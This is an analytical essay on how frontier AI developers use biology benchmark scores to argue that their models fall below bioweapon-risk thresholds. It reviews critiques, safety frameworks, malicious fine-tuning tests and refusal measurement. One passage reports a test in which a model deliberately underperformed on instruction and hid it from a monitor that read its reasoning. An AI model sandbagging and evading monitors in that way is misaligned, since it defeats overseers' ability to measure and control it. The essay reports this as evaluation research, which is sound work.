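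Righetti also suspected that o1-preview could have scored higher. The model had to answer each question in one go, without the experts' software, whereas a person using it could split the problem into steps. An older version of Claude 3.5 had scored about 50%. But in a pilot study, the US AI Safety Institute had given o1-preview and other models DNA software and found no clear effect on their scores on this test. Righetti replied that people can take months to find the best way to use a new model, which is true but would apply to almost any low score.

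The Cloning Scenarios result was also imprecise. OpenAI used 33 questions, so 39.4% means the model got 13 right. GPT-4o and both versions of the smaller model o1-mini also got 13. Ties are not very surprising with so few questions, though Righetti wondered whether something had gone wrong with the measurement.

### Why Righetti did not call the model "high"

Righetti concluded that these tests did not show whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of "high", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Righetti would have needed evidence that people with basic training could create a threat with the model's help, and matching experts at choosing corrections to faulty protocols falls far short of showing that. OpenAI, to conclude that the model did not meet the definition, had only an easy test that the model passed, a harder one without an expert score, and a low score on a test that might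 be harder than the task.

So Righetti undercut OpenAI's claim but did not rebut it. The 81% figure would not have supported the stronger conclusion that o1-preview troubleshot experiments as well as PhD scientists and that the "medium" rating was therefore false.

OpenAI's wording had another weakness, unrelated to the scores. The definition of "high" required assistance that enabled someone with basic training, and a model can assist a person without doing the hands-on work. If the need for hands-on skills were enough to keep a model below "high", no text-only model could ever reach it, and OpenAI would have had no reason to run the three tests.

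The rating may well have been right anyway. In 2025, the Active Site trial gave novices models stronger than o1-preview and found no significant increase in the number who finished the core tasks. That result does not strengthen the argument OpenAI made in September 2024, because OpenAI could not have known it then. But a critic who had claimed that o1-preview was "high" would now find that hard to defend.

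### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI does not seem to have replied to Righetti publicly. In December 2024 it released the full o1 model, with the same "medium" rating and the same sentence about hands-on skills. But OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) presented different evidence, which filled several of the gaps Righetti had identified.

For the Gryphon questions, OpenAI now reported a consensus score of 80% for the experts and a median of 57% for individual experts. Every model beat the median, but none beat the consensus. Righetti's suspicion that 69% might match an expert was therefore correct for a typical individual, but not for a group.

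OpenAI also introduced its written version of ProtocolQA. The 19 scientists who took it had a median score of 42% and a consensus score of 57%, and every model scored below both. These results were the best new evidence for OpenAI's claim, and they suggest that the answer options had helped o1-preview a great deal on the original test.

But a score below the median scientist's isn't necessarily a clear failure. A scientist who scores 42% on this test could probably still teach a beginner a lot, so a model that scores somewhat lower might too. On BioLP-Bench, another written troubleshooting test, o1-preview nearly matched the experts, scoring 36% against their average of 38.4%. Righetti had already mentioned the o1-preview result in October. The experts were graduate students, so the baseline is somewhat lower than the word "expert" suggests.

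Results on these troubleshooting tests are not always consistent, either. GPT-4o and an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored fairly similarly on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA (53% and 48%), but on BioLP-Bench GPT-4o scored 17% and Claude only 7%. Righetti was less worried about this than about the missing baselines. Both o1-preview and the human experts scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA as on BioLP-Bench, which could simply mean the BioLP-Bench questions were harder.

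OpenAI no longer listed Cloning Scenarios. It added SecureBio's virology questions in the single-select format but gave no expert score for them. It also had specialists try to use o1 to design new chemical and biological threats. Under the old framework, helping experts do this was another way for a model to reach "high". The specialists tested 34 scenarios and rated none high. This evidence is relevant, but it concerns experts and new weapons rather than novices and known ones.

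The American and British AI Safety Institutes also tested o1 before its release. According to NIST, the agency that housed the American institute, they compared its biological abilities with those of o1-preview and other existing models. Such a comparison can show that a new model is no more capable than an old one, but it would not have settled the dispute about o1-preview, because nobody had established that o1-preview was below the threshold.

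The December evidence was clearly better, but it came only about seven weeks after Righetti's essay, so it is hard to credit the essay with the improvement. Recruiting 19 scientists takes time, and OpenAI may have been planning to do it before the essay appeared.

### Stein-Perlman's complaint about missing explanations

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website tracking what AI companies do about safety, complained that by spring 2025 the scores had risen but the companies' explanations had not improved much. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. His main objection was that the models' results often looked strong, and the companies usually did not explain why such results were a sign of safety.

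The clearest example was OpenAI's o3. OpenAI said several of its tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would put them in the High category. It reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI said the first was close to saturation, and on the other three o3 matched the experts or beat them by a wide margin. OpenAI did not explain why these results meant "on the cusp", or what result would have put o3 in the High category.

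Stein-Perlman had made the criticism more strongly in an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, which accused OpenAI of giving no justification at all. Both posts say that the results seem to suggest that o3 has dangerous biological abilities, and certainly don't seem to rule them out. The scores support the second point, which undercuts OpenAI's claim, but they are much weaker evidence that o3 had the abilities. A model close to a threshold but still below it would also be expected to score high, so the scores don't conflict with "on the cusp".

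Anthropic's explanation was incomplete in a different way. The company said that Claude Opus 4 might have reached its threshold but the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had not. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, and Stein-Perlman answered that a less capable model can still be dangerous. Anthropic set thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what those thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

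For the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had said that its LAB-Bench test was saturated and could no longer validly rule out the capability. It did not repeat the warning for Claude 4. This point is stronger than most outside criticism because Anthropic had already accepted that a high score on the test left the question open.

Stein-Perlman also complained about poor elicitation. For example, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then about 0.72 after recalculating to give the model several attempts. But the main examples came from hacking and AI research, where the companies relied on fairly low scores. In biology, the published scores were already high. Better elicitation might have raised them further, but it would not have supplied the missing step from a high score to a conclusion about safety.

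One reader replied that Anthropic's demanding thresholds were reasonable if the tests were nearly worthless as measures of real ability. Short questions do not require a model to remember a long project or learn from it, which the reader thought explained much of the gap between test scores and practical usefulness. That is a fair reason not to treat a high score as a crossed threshold, but a developer that believes it should say so and name the evidence it does rely on. In the essay, Stein-Perlman similarly asks companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, and suggests that this should be easy.

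None of the three companies seems to have published a direct reply. By late August 2025 all three, along with xAI, were saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, and the argument had partly moved on to whether their safeguards worked. These statements accompanied new models, so they don't show that the companies accepted the criticism of the old ones.

### Adding the experts to Google's chart

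Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, which critics told Fortune (2025) broke the company's public commitments. Google later published its results in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) and a separate model card, and said the model had not reached its CBRN threshold. At the time, a model reached that threshold if it could significantly assist people with few resources, making them substantially more able to cause mass casualties.

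Google was more open than OpenAI had been about the limits of multiple-choice tests. It said that the information they cover is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm, so a model that cannot answer the questions is less likely to be able to cause it. Only low scores would be reassuring under this reasoning, which Righetti had also used, so readers needed to know whether Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were low.

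Google's chart gave results for six sets of questions: SecureBio's virology test, three parts of LAB-Bench, and the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so a reader could see that it was better than its predecessors, but not whether it was better than a biologist. Stein-Perlman complained that it was unclear whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

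In October 2025, Reed and colleagues, including Righetti, redrew the chart with human scores from earlier studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

The chart exaggerated the model's advantage in virology because it compared the model's single-select score with the experts' multiple-response score. Leaving out virology changes the overall result only slightly. The model still beat the experts on at least two of the remaining five tests and was not clearly behind on the others.

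This undercut part of Google's case, because by Google's own reasoning the multiple-choice tests could support the claim only if the model did badly on them, and it had not. But Google had never said that the model was below human experts. Reed and colleagues presented the human scores to help readers understand the results and their possible implications, and did not say that the model had crossed the threshold.

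Google also had evidence that the new chart did not affect. Its experts had judged the model's answers to open-ended questions and found many of the answers detailed and accurate. Google accepted that the model might lower barriers at several stages of an attack, but said it did not consistently or completely get people through the most difficult stages. In a separate exercise described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5*, outside specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers with limited time and resources. They found the model's steps "too broad and high level" to enable a malicious actor.

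Those findings bear more directly on the threshold than any multiple-choice score, but readers could not check them because Google did not publish the prompts, the answers or the standard the model would have had to meet. The outside specialists had also tested a preview version, not the final model. Once the human scores were on the chart, the claim rested mostly on evidence that only Google and its testers had seen.

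Reed and colleagues compared the Gemini report with those for o3 and Claude Opus 4, and found that none of the three concretely specified what results would have led the company to a different conclusion. They recommended that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk. They accepted that companies may have good reasons for judging the evidence as a whole, so they did not ask for fixed pass marks.

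Before finishing the paper, Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the three companies' safety teams and asked them to raise any disagreements. This was the closest any of these disputes came to a formal exchange.

### What Google changed

Google released Deep Think, a stronger version of the model, in August 2025, two months before Reed and colleagues published their chart. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) repeats the "necessary, but not sufficient" reasoning and reports higher scores on all the multiple-choice tests. This time Google said it needed more evidence to decide whether the model had reached the threshold, and it added safeguards as a precaution. It cited the model's technical knowledge in certain scenarios rather than a particular score.

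Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November, a month after the chart. The report's multiple-choice chart again lists only Gemini models, so readers still had to find the human scores themselves.

The rest of the evidence had changed. Google's experts now compared the model's help with what they could find on the web, and concluded that the model mostly saved time. Outside testers found that it might save time for people with technical training, but that it gave people with less training minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Google also considered preliminary results from a randomised laboratory trial with novices, apparently the one that Active Site published in 2026. That trial had used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it was only indirect evidence about the new model.

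Google cited the expert testing, the open-ended questions, the laboratory trial and the outside tests when it summarized why it thought Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold, but not the multiple-choice scores. A critic could still add human experts' scores to the chart, but even if the model far outscored them, that would not contradict any of the evidence Google cited.

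## Which below-threshold claims do developers still make, and can scores reach them?

When Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below its threshold in November 2025, its two main rivals had already stopped making that claim about their own strongest models. Anthropic stopped first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stronger protections attached to the first of its two CBRN thresholds. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it explained, in a statement Ho and Berg quote, that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". It later called the decision precautionary and attributed it to the model's better results on the company's own evaluations.

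Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified, even though they saw no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. These views are consistent because "we cannot rule it out" describes the state of the evidence and can be true of a model that turns out to be harmless.

Within about three months, the other leading American developers had taken similar positions.

| When | Model | What the developer said about help with known weapons |
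|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Could not clearly rule it out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Treated as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Needed more evidence to decide |
| August 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | Might have dangerous biology abilities |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | "Conservatively treated" as having the ability |
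| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | "Precautionarily" treated as High |

None of these is a finding that the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI has made such a finding in cybersecurity. It first announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, then said in its September 2026 model report that Astra "meets our Critical threshold."

Anthropic's wording is less consistent. The summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", where CB-1 is the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. The body says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold, and that the test results suggest this one "may cross" it. The longer discussion doesn't support reading the summary as an admission that the model has crossed the threshold.

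For these models, there is no longer a below-threshold claim for a high virology score to rebut. The developer has seen the score, accepted that the danger cannot be ruled out, and added safeguards.

Developers also have less reason to keep measuring. OpenAI may retire two of its four tests for the High threshold because models already score close to the maximum. Anthropic says it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the safeguards for it are in place. That is reasonable for a company deciding what to do next, but it could leave the question unanswered for years.

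A model's safeguards can fail in ways that no test of its knowledge would reveal. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. An outsider worried about a model that its developer already treats as dangerous would probably learn more from checking the filters than from running VCT again.

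### The claims that remain

Developers still make below-threshold claims about more demanding thresholds and some open-weight models. Google's claim about Gemini 3 Pro is an exception because it concerned a flagship model and the company's main CBRN threshold.

| Claim | Date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b does not reach High, even after hostile training | August 2025 | Scores on biology tests, including question sets |
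| Gemini 3 Pro is below Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold | November 2025 | Expert and outside testing, open-ended questions, a laboratory trial |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | September 2026 | Experts' accounts of the model's weaknesses |
| GPT-6 Astra is below Critical in biology and chemistry | September 2026 | Low scores on four biological design tests |

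Other developers have published less. Amazon cleared Nova Premier in 2025 using automated question sets, expert probing and uplift studies, so question scores were only part of its case. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found Meta's biological testing of Llama 4 less comprehensive than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. They knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run such tests. xAI changed its position within weeks, so that list may have soon been out of date.

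If a developer has said nothing about whether its model is below a danger threshold, an outsider who gets a high VCT score from the model has no claim to rebut or undercut. The score may still be the first public evidence about the model's virology abilities, and in that case it is a reason to ask the developer for a claim and the evidence behind it.

### OpenAI's low scores on biological design

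OpenAI reserves its Critical level for models that can help experts create new threats or fully automate the work. It thinks a model would have to overcome several obstacles to reach that level, including coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens. Its four tests of Astra concentrated on design. In each, the model makes predictions about experiments on proteins or viruses, and most of the data came from scientists' unpublished work.

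| What the model predicts | Astra's best score | OpenAI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How small changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How readily some bat coronaviruses enter mammal cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra reached none of the marks, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. This is the old argument from a low score, applied to a higher threshold. OpenAI says the protein test is more constrained than open-ended design, so a model that does badly on the test probably has limited ability at open-ended design too.

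Astra failed some tests more clearly than others, reaching 60% of the mark for coronaviruses but 88% for the gene-therapy virus. OpenAI says the marks for its three new tests were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Another panel might have set the first mark at 0.5, and Astra would have passed.

The tests also do not fully match the threshold. An expert who is already good at design, or who has specialised design software, might need the model for something else, so a model with weak design skills could still help. And the four tests do not directly cover the second route to Critical, in which the model does everything itself.

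A VCT score does not contradict any of this evidence, since Astra can be excellent at troubleshooting and poor at predicting how an altered protein behaves. A much better result from Astra on the design tests themselves would undercut OpenAI's claim, and a team might get one by giving it better tools. SecureBio's outside testing already suggests that Astra has more ability in this area than the four low scores indicate. SecureBio found that two versions of Astra were the first models it had tested to produce workable protein designs within its limits on time and computing power. On another task, reproducing biological AI models from published papers, Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

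Past results on these tests give another reason for caution about low scores. On the protein-binding test that OpenAI has now retired, Astra scored zero and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%, against a mark of 30%. Each question had five candidates, only one of which was right. If naming that one was enough for credit, random guessing would have scored about 20%. Scores below that level suggest the models misunderstood what the test required, perhaps by naming several candidates, so the scores are weak evidence of how much biochemistry the models knew.

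A low score is also weaker evidence of low ability if the model could have done badly on purpose. OpenAI tested whether it would notice this by instructing Astra to underperform on WMDP, which cut the model's accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly.

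This shows that Astra can secretly underperform when told to, though OpenAI does not report that the model did so on the design tests. The result matters much more for the claim that Astra is below Critical, which depends on low scores reflecting its full ability, than for its classification as High, which rests on high scores.

### Anthropic's claim after high scores

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 from almost the opposite results. Its CB-2 threshold is the ability to replace a weapons team's world-leading specialist. Anthropic used two automated tests of biological design and prediction, and the model did well on both.

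In the first test, the model had to analyse measurements of RNA sequences and design better sequences. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1 beat the 90th percentile of that group at prediction, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers.

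The second test covered the assembly of the same type of gene-therapy virus as OpenAI's test, and Dyno developed both versions. Anthropic set its pass mark at the score of a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available protein model. Mythos 5.1 passed without any training examples. On OpenAI's version, a simple use of ESM-2 scores 0.288, so Astra's 0.528 would have passed by a wide margin if OpenAI had chosen the same type of mark. The versions differ, and Astra had 5,000 labelled examples to learn from, which makes ESM-2 easier to beat. But whether a developer reports a pass or a failure clearly depends a lot on the mark it chooses.

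Anthropic considers the automated tests necessary but not sufficient, so it did not treat the two passes as decisive. It bases its conclusion mainly on *red-teaming*, in which people try to get dangerous help from the model. Experts rated the model's contribution from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights on the level of a world-leading expert), and none gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

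The experts also said that the model kept returning to the same design however they prompted it, rarely produced an idea they considered new, and presented optimistic plans until someone challenged them. It made mistakes that only an expert would catch. These weaknesses are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a leading specialist, and no score on a fixed set of questions can show that the model has overcome them.

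However, the human evidence is thin in places. Three chemists whose assessments ranged from 0 to 3 do not establish much about chemistry. Most participants also used an earlier version of the model without its safety training, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were worse in that version. The company says this modestly reduces its confidence.

One exercise gave a result less favourable to Anthropic's claim. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible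 without the model.

This looks rather like a model making up for missing expertise, which is what CB-2 covers. The specialists noticed a trade-off that the model had missed, and planning a defence on paper falls far short of developing a weapon. With only five teams, one unusually able generalist could also have produced the result. But the result is better evidence against the CB-2 claim than any troubleshooting score, because it comes from a comparison between people with the scarce expertise and people without it.

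Showing that the model helps experts isn't enough to rebut the claim, because a model can help a professional a great deal without replacing the team member with the rarest skills. Anthropic said the earlier Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but also that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic called the below-threshold judgment "much less clear" than for previous models.

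Scores on design tasks are still rising. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 85.1% for the newest model on a protein design task where Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. Anthropic reached its below-threshold conclusion despite high scores, so further gains of this kind will not undercut it unless the model also shows better ideas and judgement.

### Does troubleshooting matter for novel weapons?

Anthropic counts VCT scores only as evidence about known weapons, which its CB-1 threshold covers. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, far above the virologists' average, and the company used that result only in discussing CB-1. OpenAI likewise lists VCT among its tests for the High threshold but not for Critical. Both companies therefore assume that answers to troubleshooting questions are weak evidence of a model's ability to do novel work.

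VCT's design supports them, because its answer key records virologists' consensus and so can't give credit for an idea those experts have not had. A model could answer every question correctly and still have nothing original to offer. The red-teamers described Mythos 5.1 in roughly this way, as reliable at reviewing and recombining published work but weak at going beyond it.

OpenAI's experts saw something similar in a different model. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a pilot in which two leading pandemic scientists tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They deliberately used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. They reported that the model struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or novel. Two experts are a small panel, and an expert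 attacker would presumably ask better questions, but the weakness is more credible because testers at two companies reported it.

Troubleshooting skill is still relevant, because a project to make something new consists largely of ordinary laboratory work and can fail for ordinary reasons. One weakness Anthropic considers disqualifying is that Mythos 5.1 misjudges how much detail laboratory protocols need and plans experiments that ignore the limits it was given. A very high score on practical laboratory questions is in tension with that assessment, and Anthropic could reasonably be asked to explain the difference. But the score doesn't refute the assessment, because picking out true statements about a failed experiment is easier than planning a feasible one.

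A VCT score bears on at most one supporting point in the developer's case about novel weapons, and the points about ideas and strategic judgement don't depend on it. A low score would have been more useful, because a model that could not troubleshoot known experiments would be unlikely to substitute for a leading virologist.

OpenAI has started to build tests closer to the higher threshold. Turner quotes the GPT-6.2 report on three of them:

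- Bio-Probe asks the model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- EUREKA-Bench asks it to invent new methods in computational biology, and grades their accuracy and their novelty separately.
- A simulation by Sequitur Research asks it to run several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms, including recovery from its own mistakes.

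These three tests cover abilities that the four design tests mostly leave out, so a high score on them would be much more relevant to the Critical threshold than a high score on VCT. But OpenAI describes all three as exploratory. Bio-Probe has only 21 results, so several lucky predictions could change the conclusion. OpenAI also has not yet decided what result in the laboratory simulation would be worrying, and until it does, no result there can do much to support or rebut its claim.

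### Are novices the wrong people to test?

Some critics think trials like Active Site's are weak evidence about the worst dangers, because the people most able to cause a catastrophe are not novices. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, and American investigators blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on a senior biodefence researcher. Trained people can also benefit from a better model sooner, so experts may have been benefiting for years by the time a trial shows that novices do.

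The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder given the chance. There would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with a doctorate in biology. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, someone with a doctorate would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

Whether that is plausible depends on how many difficult stages an attack has. About 6% of Active Site's participants completed the core tasks, so even an expert who never failed would be only about 17 times as likely to complete them. If an attack had two independent stages with the same advantage, the expert would be 289 times as likely to get through both, and with three stages, nearly 5,000 times as likely to get through them all. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why people who see an attack as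 a long chain of hard steps worry more about experts, while those who think one or two obstacles matter most worry more about novices.

The objection is right about CB-2 and Critical, which a trial with novices cannot test, but not about OpenAI's High threshold. It also leaves out people with intermediate skills, such as biology graduates with some laboratory experience, who outnumber people with doctorates and are more capable than beginners.

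VCT is probably most informative about this middle group, who can describe a failed experiment properly and act on the model's advice. But neither of OpenAI's current thresholds covers help to trained people with known threats, so a high score may be good evidence of increased risk without contradicting a claim that the model is below either threshold. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold fits this group better, but Anthropic already treats its strongest models as above it.

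### The open-weight model gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone could download it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add filters and switch the model off if necessary. It can't do either to copies that other people have downloaded, and those people can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A developer therefore relies more on a below-threshold claim when it releases an open model than when it keeps the model closed.

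OpenAI tested what a hostile user could turn gpt-oss into by training it to stop refusing and then to do better at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, which it called *malicious fine-tuning*. It concluded that the resulting versions still did not reach its High capability threshold. This is a stronger form of elicitation than ordinary prompting, and it addresses the most obvious weakness of a low score, which is that the model may be capable of more than the test showed.

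METR reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had fully dealt with five of the urgent ones and partly with the sixth. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17, but METR counted eight. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It made one substantive edit at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change.

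Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the test about faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 was close to the High threshold and had scored above the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests but ProtocolQA. METR inferred that whether a model counted as High might depend on this one test. It asked for further checks, and OpenAI fixed a version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. OpenAI also trained the hostile versions on protocols into which o3 had inserted errors, to prepare them for this type of question.

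If METR's inference was right, a question score could count directly against this claim. Training gpt-oss to beat the experts on ProtocolQA would remove an important reason for placing it below High, but would not show that the model could help a novice make a weapon.

METR could not establish how much ProtocolQA counted toward a High rating. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for that rating, and OpenAI replied that its process is holistic. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them or the reasons for them. The request for clear criteria was the recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed.

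Later results suggest that a simple count of passed tests doesn't determine OpenAI's rating. o3 and GPT-6 Astra each passed three of four tests and fell short on ProtocolQA, yet OpenAI placed o3 just below High and treated Astra as High. Both decisions may be sensible, because the sets of tests were not identical and Astra is a much stronger model. OpenAI now publishes a pass mark for each test, such as 31% on VCT, roughly the 80th percentile of the virologists. An outsider can therefore see which tests a model passes, but still can't work out the rating from them.

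OpenAI also considered only an attacker with few resources, so METR was not asked about cases such as a biology start-up retraining the model at great expense and publishing the result. A high score from that effort would show that the model could be made more capable than OpenAI's versions, but OpenAI could reply that its claim never covered that case.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a rare numerical estimate from outside OpenAI. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model* (Greenblatt, 2025), he put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High at perhaps 25%, and the chance for o3 at 35%. He calls the evaluations reasonable but does not accept that they rule out High. Although he criticises the evidence, his estimate still makes OpenAI's conclusion more likely right than wrong.

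A 25% chance can still matter a great deal. Greenblatt guessed that the release would cause around 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism, but tentatively supported it for its expected longer-term benefits, including for safety research. The estimate is a personal judgment, not derived from the test scores. Greenblatt also points out that OpenAI's tests give fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss was little better than other open models, which doesn't settle whether all of them were dangerous.

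Virology scores raise a doubt about one of OpenAI's precautions. The company said it had filtered hazardous material out of the training data. Greenblatt expected good filtering to lower VCT scores sharply, but there was no obvious drop. Greenblatt thought the filtering had probably done very little, but still gave a 40% chance that it had a big effect. The scores are more useful here than against the claim about novices, because the questions test something close to what OpenAI said it had done.

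One commenter on the essay thought OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss heavily towards well-known tests, and said it did much worse on private or unusual ones and often made things up. Greenblatt agreed that the model might be less capable than it appeared. If so, a critic who used its public scores to challenge the below-High claim would be relying on its least representative results.

OpenAI has since become more cautious about its smaller closed models. In 2026 it treated Terra and Luna, the smaller companions of GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in biology too. That leaves fewer closed models where someone could use a troubleshooting score to dispute a claim about novices.

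## What can outsiders test for themselves?

An outsider can check part of a below-threshold claim by getting a question set, running the model on it, comparing the score with that of human experts, and comparing the result with the developer's report. Running the model is usually the hardest step, because the public version has safeguards and the developer has usually tested a version without them.

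### Getting the questions

LAB-Bench and WMDP are public, but they are weaker evidence of practical help than VCT, and their questions may be in newer models' training data. SecureBio keeps three of its other tests private: one on molecular biology, one on human pathogens and one on very specialised knowledge. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench and the Bio-Probe test that Turner describes are also private. Keeping questions private makes misuse and leaks less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating many of the most informative tests.

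Outsiders can still cite other people's results. SecureBio publishes all its model scores on a dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies. The dashboard includes a "Bio Capabilities Index" that combines the tests into one number. The index is useful for tracking progress, but a critic would do better to cite scores on individual tests, since the combined score has no obvious expert baseline.

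*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. It found that many tasks in biology tests were no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risks. So an outsider could report results on the hard questions separately, as long as they chose those questions before seeing the new model's answers.

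### Running a model that refuses

Safeguards interfere with testing much more in some models than in others. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, gave 52 models from ten developers 398 prompts that they thought a model should refuse for general users. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. They recorded only whether a model supplied what the prompt asked for, not whether the answer was right, so a BioTIER score does not directly measure knowledge.

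Models also refuse legitimate questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly a quarter of BioTIER's 144 benign prompts, mostly those close to a hazardous topic. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, refusal rates on routine research tasks ranged from 7% to 74% across 16 combinations of model and supporting software. VCT covers methods that could also be used in weapons work, so a model with strict safeguards may refuse many of its questions.

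Suppose a model would get 61% of the VCT questions right with its safeguards off, and that its filters block questions at random. Its score then depends on how the tester counts refusals:

| Questions refused | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| 60% | 24% | 61% | 84% |
| 90% | 6% | 61% | 96% |

When the model refuses 60% of the questions and every refusal counts as wrong, it still narrowly beats the average virologist's score of 22%. Safeguards can only lower a score, so a high score despite them is good evidence that the model has the knowledge.

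If the filters refuse 90% of the questions, the same model scores 6%. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the filters, but a reader who saw only the score might conclude that the model knew much less than a virologist. Unless the tester reports how often the model refused, a low score from a released model is very weak evidence of what the model knows.

Leaving out refusals gives the right score here only because the imaginary filter blocks questions at random, which real filters don't. The first and last columns are safer to use, because the score without safeguards must lie between them if the safeguards don't affect the answers that get through. The gap between them is 10 points when the model refuses a tenth of the questions and 90 points when it refuses nine-tenths.

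Some refusals are also hard to spot. A model may avoid the question by replying with general information, and an automatic scorer would mark that reply as a wrong answer. Marshall and colleagues counted such replies as refusals and had three other models vote on each one.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports results for several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. The four versions on its VCT chart all scored between about 59% and 62% when refused questions were left out. In this case, changing the safeguards seems to have had little effect on the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

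### The same model on a different day

Developers can change a model's safeguards after its release without changing its name. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, using the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused in May | In July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
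| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

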